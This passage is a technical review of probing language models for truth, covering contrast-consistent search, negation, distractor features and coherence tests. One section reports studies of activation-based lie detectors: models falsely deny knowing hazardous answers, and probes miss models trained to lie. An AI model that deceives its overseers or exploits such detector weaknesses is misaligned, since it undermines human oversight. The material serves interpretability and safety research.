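Burns and colleagues tried two such methods on their own pairs. One projects the differences onto their first principal component, and the other looks for a direction along which they form two clusters. Neither uses the CCS loss. Their average accuracies were 70.1% and 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS, so they achieved more than 98% of its accuracy. (The exception was T0, where the first principal component got only 65.3% and CCS got 77.6%.)

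The similarity isn't a coincidence. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Both have an average of zero over the dataset, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s^+)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s^-)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^+ s^-\big] .$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from the threshold, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term increases the variance when the activations in a pair lie on opposite sides, as the consistency loss requires. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest variance, so it has much the same objective as CCS.

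Which texts are paired matters much more. Vicidomini found $t_P$ by comparing true and false statements of the same polarity. If the equation holds, pairing each statement with its own negation would have removed $t_P$ from the differences.

### Where the derivation could fail

The equation describes average activations, but a probe works on individual ones. For CCS to work, the differences along $t_G$ must be large compared with everything else that changes between a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues state this as a requirement that the language model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. If a probe trained with labels can't separate true from false on the same activations, CCS can't either.

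The derivation also assumes that "not" shifts every activation by the same amount. Subtracting the averages removes a constant shift, but not the variation around it. Suppose half of the negated statements contain "isn't" and the other half "doesn't", and the two words affect the last token's activation differently. A probe could then classify the affirmative statement as true in every "isn't" pair and false in every "doesn't" pair. Its loss would be very low because its outputs for each pair would be opposite and confident, but those outputs would be unrelated to truth. Burns and colleagues guard against a similar problem by subtracting separate averages for each prompt wording. This is harder with natural sentences, where almost every statement has its own wording.

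Another assumption is that about half of the affirmative statements are true. If 90% of them are, the average of $\tau$ is 0.8 instead of 0. Subtracting the averages puts the true affirmative statements at only $0.2\,t_G$ and the false ones at $-1.8\,t_G$, leaving aside $t_P$. In 90% of the pairs, both activations lie close to the threshold, where a little scatter can put them on the wrong side. Changing $b$ doesn't help, because it moves both outputs in a pair in the same direction. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance, and argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised. This matters most for the questions that motivated CCS, since nobody can check a dataset's balance without knowing the answers.

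CCS also does not account for statements that are neither true nor false. Burns and colleagues compare the confidence loss to the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes with more than two classes on 16 language models. The probes learned directions for "true" and "false" that were not exact opposites, and the probe that generalised best gave the least opposed directions. This finding hardly affects the derivation if a dataset contains only clearly true and clearly false statements, because the averages of two equally large groups always lie on opposite sides of the overall average. With vague or unverifiable statements, however, a low output may not mean that the model treats a statement as false.

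### CCS on real negations

Levinstein and Herrmann were among the first to test CCS on pairs of statements that differ by the word "not". They used LLaMA 30B and the same statements about scientific facts and companies as in their test of supervised classifiers. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57% across training runs. The table gives the results they report in detail.

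| Layer (of 60) | Loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes classified nearly every affirmative statement as true and nearly every negated one as false. They detected whether a statement was negated, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages and divided by the standard deviations, as Burns and colleagues recommend.

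The 56.8% accuracy probably doesn't reflect any information about truth. The probe's outputs averaged 0.990 for the statements and 0.012 for their negations, so it can have preferred the negation in at most about 2% of pairs. Its accuracy must therefore be within about 2 points of the score for always choosing the same side, and that score exceeds 50% whenever the labels aren't perfectly balanced.

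At layer 52, the averages rule out a probe that consistently detects "not", but the low loss means that the probe still gave confident, opposite outputs for most pairs. It seems to have classified the affirmative statement as true in roughly 40% of pairs and the negated one as true in the rest, regardless of which was true. A feature like the difference between "isn't" and "doesn't" would produce this pattern. Levinstein and Herrmann say only that the probe achieved a low loss in some other way.

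Bürger and colleagues got much better results with the post-trained LLaMA-3-8B, training CCS on pairs of affirmative statements and their negations. The table adds the CCS results to the comparison from the last section. It uses the figures from the first version of their paper and includes standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Test | CCS (%) | Logistic regression (%) | TTPD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
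| Affirmative and negated statements on a new topic | 82.3 ± 5.6 | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 93.9 ± 0.3 |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 70.2 ± 1.6 | 75.1 ± 0.4 |
| Lies and truthful replies in role-play | 73 ± 12 | 79 ± 8 | 95 ± 2 |

CCS's average accuracy of 82.3% suggests that it moved at least partly away from $t_P$, as the derivation predicts. The probes were trained on layer 12, where $t_G$ and $t_P$ are about equally long in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. A probe along $t_A$ might therefore get almost all affirmative statements right but only half of the negated ones, for an average of about 75%. CCS beat this by about 7 points, while the uncertainty in its average is only about 1.3 points, given a standard deviation of 5.6 points over 20 training runs.

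But it was 12 points less accurate than logistic regression, and its accuracy varied much more from run to run. The derivation predicts a single best direction, apart from its sign, but the large variation suggests that several directions achieved a low loss and that the choice between them depended on the training sample.

CCS can clearly work with real negation. The most favourable results come from Marks and Tegmark, who also trained CCS on statements about cities and their negations. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, its average accuracy on other datasets was comparable to that of probes trained with labels. CCS probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, with "larger" and "smaller" as the opposites, also transferred to affirmative statements about Spanish translations.

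### Why the results differ

The experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann and by Bürger and colleagues differ in several ways at once.

| | Levinstein and Herrmann | Bürger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA 30B, base | LLaMA-3-8B, post-trained |
| Layer | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 | 12 of 32 |
| Token | last word | full stop |
| Probe | one hidden layer of 100 units | linear |
| Statements | varied facts, and companies | six topics, five of them with a fixed template |

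The hidden layer in Levinstein and Herrmann's probes probably explains why they could detect negation. In the idealised model, each activation has one coordinate along $t_G$ and another along $t_P$. Once the averages are subtracted, the product of the two coordinates is positive for every affirmative statement and negative for every negated one. A linear probe can't compute this product, so it can't detect polarity after the subtraction, but a network with a hidden layer can approximate it.

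A linear probe might be able to detect polarity in real activations. Marks and Tegmark quote a theorem by Belrose and colleagues about groups of activations with equal averages. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and similar losses, the best linear predictor of which group an activation belongs to always gives the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover the CCS loss, and a few extreme activations can balance out many ordinary ones. But for a linear probe to produce averages of 0.990 and 0.012, about 1% of the activations would have to lie on the wrong side of the threshold and around 100 times as far from it as the rest, so the hidden layer is a much more plausible explanation.

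A linear probe might not have found truth, though. Levinstein and Herrmann report that they tried various methods and settings, got similar results, and chose to publish figures for this one. The probe at layer 52 also shows that a probe can reach a low loss on their data without detecting polarity.

The layer may be just as important. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but found that middle layers worked better for T5 and UnifiedQA. We don't know whether the last few layers of LLaMA 30B contain a usable $t_G$. Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised classifiers did poorly on negated facts in those layers, even after training on labelled negations, so CCS, which uses no labels, is unlikely to succeed there.

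The statements probably contribute too. Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities all have the same form, so inserting "not" should change their activations in a similar way. In the set of scientific facts, the verb, the position of "not" and the last word all vary, so subtracting the average activation of the negated statements removes less of the effect of "not". A probe can use what remains to reduce its loss.

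Model size doesn't explain the difference, since CCS worked with real negations in LLaMA-2-13B, which is smaller than LLaMA 30B. Training might explain it, because LLaMA 30B is older than all the models on which CCS worked, and the model Bürger and colleagues used had been post-trained. However, post-training doesn't seem to be necessary, since CCS worked on LLaMA-2 and Marks and Tegmark don't describe using post-trained versions.

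An experiment could separate most of these explanations by training two linear probes on Levinstein and Herrmann's pairs at every layer of LLaMA 30B, one with CCS and one with labels for both polarities. If both failed, the activations would lack a truth direction that covers these statements. If only the CCS probe failed, the CCS loss would be leading the probe to some other feature.

### Testing "not" after training on "Yes" and "No"

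When CCS trains on real negations, opposite outputs for a statement and its negation are weak evidence about the language model, because the training objective requires them. A fairer test would train the probe on one kind of opposite and check whether its outputs also reverse for another. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) does something close to this. Its method is called polarity-aware CCS, but it trains an ordinary CCS probe and changes only the evaluation.

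Each pair in their data consists of a harmful statement, such as a stereotype about a group, and a safe one that contradicts it. In one dataset of 625 pairs, the two differ only in "not". "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe can't tell harmful from safe by detecting it. The researchers make two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" appended and one with "No", which gives four texts per pair. They train the probe to give opposite outputs for the two versions of the same statement. The loss doesn't require opposite outputs for the harmful and the safe statement.

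Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $q^+$ and $q^-$ those for the harmful one. The Contradiction Index is

$$\text{CI} = p^+ q^+ + p^- q^- .$$

It is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and fully rejects the other, and 1 if it always outputs 1 after "Yes" and 0 after "No". A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything gets 0.5.

The second measure, Polar Consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other. It averages $(p^+ - q^-)^2$ and $(p^- - q^+)^2$, and makes the result negative if the probe scores the safe statement higher after one answer and the harmful one higher after the other. The ideal value is 0, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 also gets 0, so this measure is of little use on its own.

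As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the average Contradiction Index by 0.322. Using pairs that contradict each other through different wording rather than "not" changed it by only 0.073. These averages include only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy. In those layers, the outputs depended on the meaning of "not", not just the presence of an extra word. Since the probe's training rewarded only the contrast between "Yes" and "No", this is some evidence that this contrast shares a direction with the contrast between a statement and its negation.

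But the symmetry was far from complete. Only 28% of the layers in these larger models reached 75% accuracy. The median Contradiction Index that the researchers associate with this accuracy is 0.41, not much better than the 0.5 that an always undecided probe would get. A probe would get about 0.41 if it gave the safe statement 0.71 and the harmful one 0.29 after "Yes", and the reverse after "No".

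The choice of statements can also make it hard to tell a truth probe from a probe for something else. For example, adding "not" to an insulting stereotype makes it both more accurate and less offensive, so a probe that detects offensiveness would reverse its outputs just as a truth probe would.

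## Does opposite behaviour under negation single out truth?

Other properties besides truth and offensiveness can reverse when a researcher adds "not" to a sentence. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that for any way of dividing a list of yes-no questions into two groups, there is a probe that divides them that way and has zero loss under contrast-consistent search (CCS). The CCS loss therefore doesn't favour truth over any other way of answering the questions.

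### A perfect probe for every rule

Let $h(q)$ be 1 or 0 for each question $q$, according to any rule, even a coin toss. Consider a probe that outputs

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

for the texts that end in "Yes" and "No". The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero as well. The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is $h(q)$.

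With two questions there are four possible rules.

| Rule | "Are cats mammals?" ($p^+$, $p^-$) | "Is Paris in Italy?" ($p^+$, $p^-$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Always "Yes" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Always "No" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

With $N$ questions there are $2^N$ rules, and all of them have a loss of zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for outputs in between. They first correct the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their version takes whichever output is closest to 0 or 1 and squares its distance from that value. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair. Its loss is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. Subtracting both outputs from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is still 0.02, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Each pair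 can be flipped separately, so any probe can be turned into a probe for any other rule without changing its loss.

### Could a linear probe learn any rule?

These theorems apply to probes in general, but CCS uses linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express most of these rules, and that training may not find the ones it can express. In the last section's idealised model, for example, a linear probe had to use $t_G$, because nothing else in the activations reversed under negation.

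Even a linear probe can fit almost any labels on a small training set, because it has thousands of weights. Subtracting the averages rules out only "always Yes" and "always No". On new questions, however, a probe fitted to an arbitrary rule would follow that rule no better than chance unless the activations contained a matching feature.

In practice, it matters which features reverse between the two texts and which of them training finds. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm, and that nobody has given a good reason to think any of these favours truth. If CCS finds truth, the logic of its loss isn't the reason. They then show that ordinary linear probes find other features.

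### Banana, Shed and Alice

In the first experiment, the researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, followed once by the claim that its sentiment was positive and once by the claim that it was negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

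Without the extra word, the unsupervised methods CCS, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering all classified the reviews well. With it, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and PCA and k-means also separated the two words well.

This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same output and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can still create a difference within each pair. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activation by $u_B$ if "Banana" follows and by $u_S$ if "Shed" follows. Subtracting the averages removes $(u_B + u_S)/2$ from every difference. What remains is

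$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u_B - u_S) \ \text{for "Banana"}, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}(u_B - u_S) \ \text{for "Shed"}.$$

A probe along this direction can give the two texts opposite outputs, and the added word alone determines which text scores higher. This requires the model to combine the word with the label, as in the XOR features Marks found.

The second experiment added to each review a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5. The post-trained T5-FLAN-XXL was more robust, so the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar result.

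The probes may not represent Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same score by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The prompt is also a somewhat unfair test. It says that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, and its final sentence begins "I think it is", so Alice's answer may be the true completion for a speaker who always copies her.

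In a third experiment, the prompt doesn't include an opinion on the text in question. It describes Alice, who sorts texts by topic but always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers, and T5-FLAN-XXL was unaffected. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models, so it is the weakest of these results.

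All three experiments use pairs with different labels, not real negations. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS failed in a similar way on real negations in LLaMA 30B.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair and group pairs with similar averages. They then subtract means and rescale the activations within each group, instead of over the whole dataset. If one group contains the "Banana" reviews, this removes all of $u_B$ from their differences, leaving only sentiment for the probe to use. Truth should remain in the differences because it has opposite signs in the two texts. It therefore cancels out of each pair's average, so the groups shouldn't depend on it.

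They tested the repair on Mistral-7B. The last two rows of the table show results for true and false claims, including common misconceptions. For the last row, the prompt introduces a Professor Smith who takes each claim literally and avoids myths.

| Accuracy (%) | Probe with labels | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94 | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
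| Alice's opinion | 85 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| Claims, ordinary prompt | 81 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 81 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 |

With random words, clustering recovered about 60% of the gap between CCS and a probe trained with labels. With Alice's opinion, it recovered about 70% of the gap for CCS but almost none for PCA. The original problem was also somewhat different in Mistral, where most CCS probes were near chance on sentiment but only a few predicted Alice's opinion, so the others must have found something else.

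Clustering made no difference to the results on the claims. The supervised probe was equally accurate with both prompts, so the information was available either way. But the unsupervised methods found it more easily when the prompt mentioned a careful professor. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same pattern in Chinchilla. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character.

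The method also assumes that a pair's average contains no information about truth, which may be a worse problem for real negations. By the last section's equations, the average for a statement and its negation is $\tau t_P$ plus a constant, where $\tau$ is the truth value of the affirmative statement. If the clustering separates pairs by $\tau$, it will put the pairs with a true affirmative statement in one group and the rest in another. The difference between the two activations is then the same for every pair in a group, either $2t_G$ or $-2t_G$, so subtracting the group's averages would remove the truth signal that the method is supposed to protect. Laurito and colleagues say that their assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more study, and the pairs in their own experiments differ in their labels rather than in the word "not".

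### "True and widely believed"

Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion by logic alone. The probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1. This includes the claim that a sentence is both true and commonly believed. If a model represents many such properties, requiring probabilities to add up to 1 won't distinguish truth from the others.

The argument needs one qualification. A probe for the property "true and widely believed" would receive S and "not S", and its output for "not S" would indicate whether "not S" is true and widely believed. This differs from the negation of "S is true and widely believed", which is "S is false or not widely believed". The table covers three pairs, and each cell gives the output for the affirmative statement, then for its negation.

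| Pair | Probe for "true" | Probe for "true and widely believed" | Probe for "widely believed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is / is not in France. | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Mâcon is / is not in France. | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The Great Wall is / is not visible from the Moon. | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

(This assumes that most people have never heard of Mâcon and believe the myth about the Great Wall.)

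All three probes pass on well-known facts. Both wrong probes fail on the obscure fact, because their outputs for the statement and its negation add up to 0 instead of 1. Only the second probe fails on the myth, while the third passes despite giving the wrong answer. Researchers can therefore rule out some alternatives to truth without labels if they include statements that most people have no opinion about.

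Other properties that a probe might track instead of truth also take opposite values for every statement and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true in some other possible world. If Paris is in Italy in that world, a probe for this property meets the negation test but is wrong about Paris. The opinions of a character with a definite view on everything would also meet the test.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore make coherence only one of four standards for a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. The standards partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a probe's probabilities for the two should add to 1. Accuracy can exclude the world where Paris is in Italy, but it can be tested only on settled facts, which tend to be easy to check and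 accepted by scientists. Uniformity rules out features specific to one topic, but not features that track a consistent character's opinions.

The fourth standard, use, may distinguish the model's beliefs from the beliefs it attributes to others. If a researcher makes a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Changing its representation of what Alice thinks about umbrellas shouldn't have this effect, unless the model is answering as Alice.

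### Adding "and" and "or"

Negation is the simplest test of coherence, and a stricter one could include statements joined by "and" or "or". Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define a measure that covers any number of related statements. A set of probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Its incoherence is its distance from the nearest coherent set,

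$$L^*(q) = \min_{p\ \text{coherent}} \ \sum_i \ell(p_i, q_i) ,$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two probabilities. For one statement and its negation, with $\ell(p, q) = 2(p-q)^2$, this is exactly the consistency loss in CCS.

Suppose a probe gives "it will be warm" a probability of 0.9, "it will rain" 0.8, and "it will be warm and it will rain" 0.5. It gives their negations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so its consistency loss is zero. But the probability that at least one of the first two statements is true would have to be $0.9 + 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.2$, which is impossible. With the same $\ell$, the incoherence of the first three probabilities is about 0.027. Hess and Levine propose training probes to reduce this broader measure, possibly over several layers and several wordings of each statement.

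Testing whether a probe that accepts two sentences also accepts the sentence joining them with "and" would exclude features of the text. A probe for the final word "Banana" accepts two sentences that end in "Banana", but rejects the joined sentence if it ends in "Shed". The test would also exclude majority opinion. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third only B. A majority believes each claim, but only one of the three believes "A and B".

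However, the *share* of people who believe a statement passes. In this example, the shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent. The shares are always coherent if each person's beliefs are consistent and complete, because an average of coherent probabilities is coherent. So no test of this kind, however many statements it includes, can distinguish a model's degree of belief from its estimate of how many reasonable people would agree.

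Logical relations between statements also narrow the possible labellings without showing which one is correct. For example, ten statements might each place the same city in a different country. If the only requirement is that a statement and its negation get opposite labels, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label the ten statements true or false. If the city must also be in exactly one of these countries, only ten remain. Learning that one of the statements is true then settles the other nine. Coherence reduces the number of labels a researcher needs, but here the researcher still needs at least one.

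The broader test might also reject the best available truth probe. The probes that Bürger and colleagues trained on simple statements were less accurate on statements with "and" or "or". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model may evaluate the parts of a compound statement before the whole, since Marks and Tegmark found that more complex statements needed later layers. If so, a probe on a single layer could look incoherent only because the model has not yet evaluated the whole statement at that layer. Hess and Levine say that high incoherence could mean either that the model has no beliefs about the subject or that the probes missed the right features.

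### Neither true nor false

Some statements may have no truth value for a model to represent. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The paper labels both these statements and their negations "neither". But the negations are arguably true, because a city that doesn't exist isn't located anywhere.

Statements of this kind can still satisfy negation symmetry, because a probe could output 0.5 for both the statement and its negation, which add up to 1. But the confidence loss in CCS penalises these outputs, and probes trained on labels have a similar problem. When the researchers gave three existing types of probe a way to express uncertainty, the probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. A probe's confident output therefore doesn't show that the model has an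 opinion.

The paper's evidence that truth and falsehood aren't exact opposites comes from two probes, one separating true statements from everything else and the other doing the same for false statements. Each probe defines a direction, and the effective rank of the two directions measures how many dimensions they span. It would be 1 if truth and falsehood lay on one axis, because the directions would be exactly opposite, and 2 if the directions were at right angles. It was 1.93 for the paper's own method and 1.73 for a more standard one.

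This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "everything else" includes the invented statements. Suppose true statements have an average activation of $t$, false ones $-t$, and invented ones $n$, at right angles to $t$ and equally long. Truth and falsehood are perfect mirror images here. The direction from the other two groups to the true statements is

$$t - \frac{-t + n}{2} = \frac{3t - n}{2} ,$$

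and the corresponding direction for false statements is $(-3t - n)/2$. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, not −1, and it rises to 0 if $n$ is three times as long as $t$. The two directions therefore fail to be opposite even though truth and falsehood are. The results do support a separate signal for unfamiliar statements, which a probe with two outputs can't report.

### Detecting "I do not know"

A lie detector can wrongly flag a denial as a lie, much as a truth probe can treat "not" as a sign of falsehood. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built a lie detector from the difference between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's average activations when playing honest and deceptive roles. They tested several such detectors on a dataset in which the model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Of the 139 lies in the dataset, 125 are false denials of knowledge.

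One detector, built from roles about knowing and denying, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was still 91%, but only because just 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials. A rule that only checked the text for a denial would have ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies with exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." Unlike adding "not", which also changes the words, this comparison varies only the truth value. The three main role-play detectors had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72 on 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On this small sample, 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so chance could explain the detectors' scores.

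They also built a direction for knowledge by comparing 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored above the range for random directions in Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840), and narrowly in Qwen (0.602), but not in Gemma (0.585), where there were only 34 lies. One of the role-play detectors also scored above the range in Mistral. The results for the knowledge direction are encouraging, but lies and honest replies still follow different questions, so the direction could partly reflect what the questions are about rather than whether the model knows the answers.

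Other types of lie detector have similar trouble when researchers carefully establish what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two probes and two other detectors on 13 models trained to lie, after checking the models' hidden beliefs against their written reasoning. All four detectors had improved with model capability when models were prompted to lie, but both probes did much worse on the models trained to lie. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the check favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning.

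## Does the model use the truth value that a probe can read?

A probe can correctly classify both affirmative and negated statements while reading something that has no effect on the model's output. To rule this out, a researcher has to change what the probe reads and check whether the model's output changes.

### Three conditions for a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property such as truth. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information to perform its task. Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, for example by causing the model to treat a false statement as true and so make a mistake.

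Each condition has a test. A probe that is accurate on held-out inputs is enough to show that an activation carries information about a property. To test for use, the researcher edits the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep their outputs. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the way that losing this information would cause. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "the man with the children". Erasing the information about singular and plural should lead to an even split between "is" and "are". If the model switched to "was" instead, the edit would have damaged something else. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes an input that the model gets wrong and edits the activation until the probes give the correct label. If the model's answer improves, the activation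 had misrepresented the property.

Changing one property of an activation without changing others is hard, because each activation carries many properties at once. If two properties are too closely correlated to change separately, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Truth and association are this closely correlated in simple affirmative statements, but inserting "not" separates them.

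Yetman accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third, and also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. This last objection matters for truth probes because a direction that affects a model's answer to "true or false?" may have no effect when the model gives advice.

### Perfect probes and poor answers

Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (November 2026) compares probes with models' own answers on negated statements. It uses 748 pairs from Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset, each with one true and one false statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether each statement was true or false, and recorded how much more probable "True" was than "False". The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of the prompt,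 two thirds of the way through the network. Laubrock trained them on labelled negated statements and tested them on held-out pairs.

The measure for both is sensitivity,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With 748 pairs, $d'$ can't exceed 4.54, which means that all or nearly all statements are in the right order. Like the AUROC, $d'$ doesn't depend on the threshold, so a model that answers "False" every time can still score well if its preference for "False" is weaker when the statement is true.

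| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Only some developers released a version from this stage.)

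The probes were perfect in every base model, but the models' answers ranged from perfect to worse than chance. For the Apertus base model, a $d'$ of −0.88 means a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one only about 27% of the time. The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" almost every time, but this bias can't explain a negative $d'$, because it affects true and false statements alike. The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because those models gave "True" and "False" only 18% to 25% of the total probability.

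Post-training fixed the answers wherever they had been poor. It helped much less on a set of varied affirmative facts, where the answers already scored close to the probes (1.79 and 2.15 for the OLMo 2 base model). Laubrock concludes that the base models represent the truth of negated statements, and that post-training changes the readout, the computation that turns this information into an answer.

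### What did the perfect probes read?

The probes alone don't support that conclusion. Every statement they were trained on contained "not", and a negated statement about a city is true exactly when the city and the country don't belong together. A probe can therefore get all of them right by reading whether the model associates the city with the country and reversing the answer, even if the model has never combined that association with "not". A single linear probe that separated true from false across both affirmative and negated statements would be much better evidence, but Laubrock trained each probe on only one of the two kinds.

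The probes trained on plain affirmative statements are more informative. On negated statements, they gave the reversed readings mentioned earlier for the base versions of OLMo 2 ($d' = -1.28$) and Apertus ($d' = -1.43$). After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way gave correct readings for both OLMo 2 ($d' = +0.69$) and Apertus ($d' = +3.05$).

Laubrock interprets the reversed readings as evidence that the direction encodes whether city and country belong together and ignores the negation. "Ignores" is probably too strong, because if "not" had no effect, a probe that sorts plain statements almost perfectly would sort the negated ones almost perfectly backwards, with a $d'$ near −4.5. The base models may have combined "not" with the rest of the sentence to some extent, but not enough to outweigh the association between city and country.

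Laubrock also suggests that the base models' answers followed this direction, but did not test this on individual statements. The averages fit the suggestion only for Apertus, where both the probe and the answers are reversed. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe is reversed (−1.28) but the answers are not (+0.80), so the answers can't simply follow the probe's direction.

The missing test could follow another experiment in the same paper. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as human- or AI-written. The model then judged 300 chat messages, and its answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe fitted to news texts in the base model. Both the probe and the trained model ranked the chat messages worse than chance, so they seem to have relied on the same misleading features. A similar correlation for negated statements, calculated separately for true and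 false ones, would show whether the model's answers depend on association.

### Where fine-tuning repairs the answer

Laubrock used two methods to find where in the network supervised fine-tuning improves the answers. The first, model stitching, combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. The hybrid works without further training because both versions started from the same weights.

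OLMo 2 and Apertus both have 32 layers. Hybrids with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model still judged negated statements well. The improvement disappeared when the first 16 layers came from the base model, with a $d'$ of 0.38 for OLMo 2 and −0.94 for Apertus. So the improvement depends mainly on layers 9 to 16. The exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain, because one OLMo 2 hybrid did better than the fine-tuned model (3.76 against 3.20 on the same 300 pairs).

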